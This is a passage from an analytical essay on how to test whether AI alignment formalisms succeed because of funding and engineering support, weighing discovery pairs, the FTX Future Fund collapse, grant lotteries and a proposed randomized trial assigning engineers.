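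A researcher could search for alignment pairs in a few months, but would probably find very few. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* notes that the pairs on Bikard's list come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Alignment researchers often publish in forum posts, which later authors cite less consistently. The method also can't find a pair if one version was never cited. Twelve pairs in which only one version survived would be a good result, and the better-backed version would have to survive in at least ten of them to make chance an unlikely explanation.

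Pairs also provide little evidence about timing. *Measure for Measure* points out that researchers who work separately may still depend on the same scientific knowledge. Two teams that invented the same formalism in 2018 had the same chips, algorithms and textbooks.

Departures of staff or funders could show what happens to a formalism when it loses backing, especially if they left for reasons unrelated to the formalism, such as illness or a visa problem. ARIA's cancelled competition wouldn't qualify, because its programme director had already lost confidence in the plan. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a better case, because it ended the FTX Future Fund, which had supported AI safety research, for reasons unrelated to the quality of that research.

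A researcher could compare the change in projects that lost this money with the change in similar ones that didn't, using the method Simcoe and Waguespack applied to hidden names. Most of the information is public, so the study would be cheap. But other funders may have rescued the most promising projects, which would make losing the money look less important than it was. Staff departures are harder to interpret, because a determined advocate can take the idea to a new employer, as Irving did with debate.

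Awarding grants partly at random would provide the clearest evidence about the effect of funding. In the simplest version, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. Proposals that win the draw should be no better on average than those that lose, so a later difference would show the effect of the grant. The British Academy has awarded small research grants this way since 2022. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because the original three years were too short to judge research funded by grants that last up to two years.

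Funders have good reasons to hesitate to use lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a simple lottery can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. Wang's 6.6 percentile points give a rough idea of what a funder might lose by ignoring scores. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits this loss by drawing lots only between proposals very close to the funding line. But according to its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, this affects very few applications, so it gives researchers fewer cases to study than a simple lottery would.

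The small number of cases would be a serious problem in alignment. If 10% of formalisms survived without a grant and 20% survived with one, a study would need about 200 formalisms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI invited only 101 full proposals in the first round of its Alignment Project. Several funders would have to combine their results over many years, and those results would cover ordinary research grants, which are very different from the support OpenAI gave RLHF.

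A more direct test would assign engineers at random. A funder could choose twenty neglected formalisms, draw ten by lot and give each of the ten three engineers for six months. This would take 15 engineer-years and cost about $6 million at $400,000 per engineer-year, plus computing. The funder would decide in advance what counted as success, such as outperforming a standard method on a realistic training task, and judge all twenty by the same rule.

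Ten formalisms are enough to detect only a large effect. If the engineers made no difference and two of the twenty were going to succeed anyway, both would be in the chosen group about 24% of the time. With five successes, the chance that all would be in that group is less than 2%. Five successes in the chosen group and none in the other would therefore be strong evidence that good formalisms had not succeeded earlier because they lacked backing. If none of the ten succeeded, supporters of the backing explanation could say that six months was too short, but they would have to say how long would be enough.
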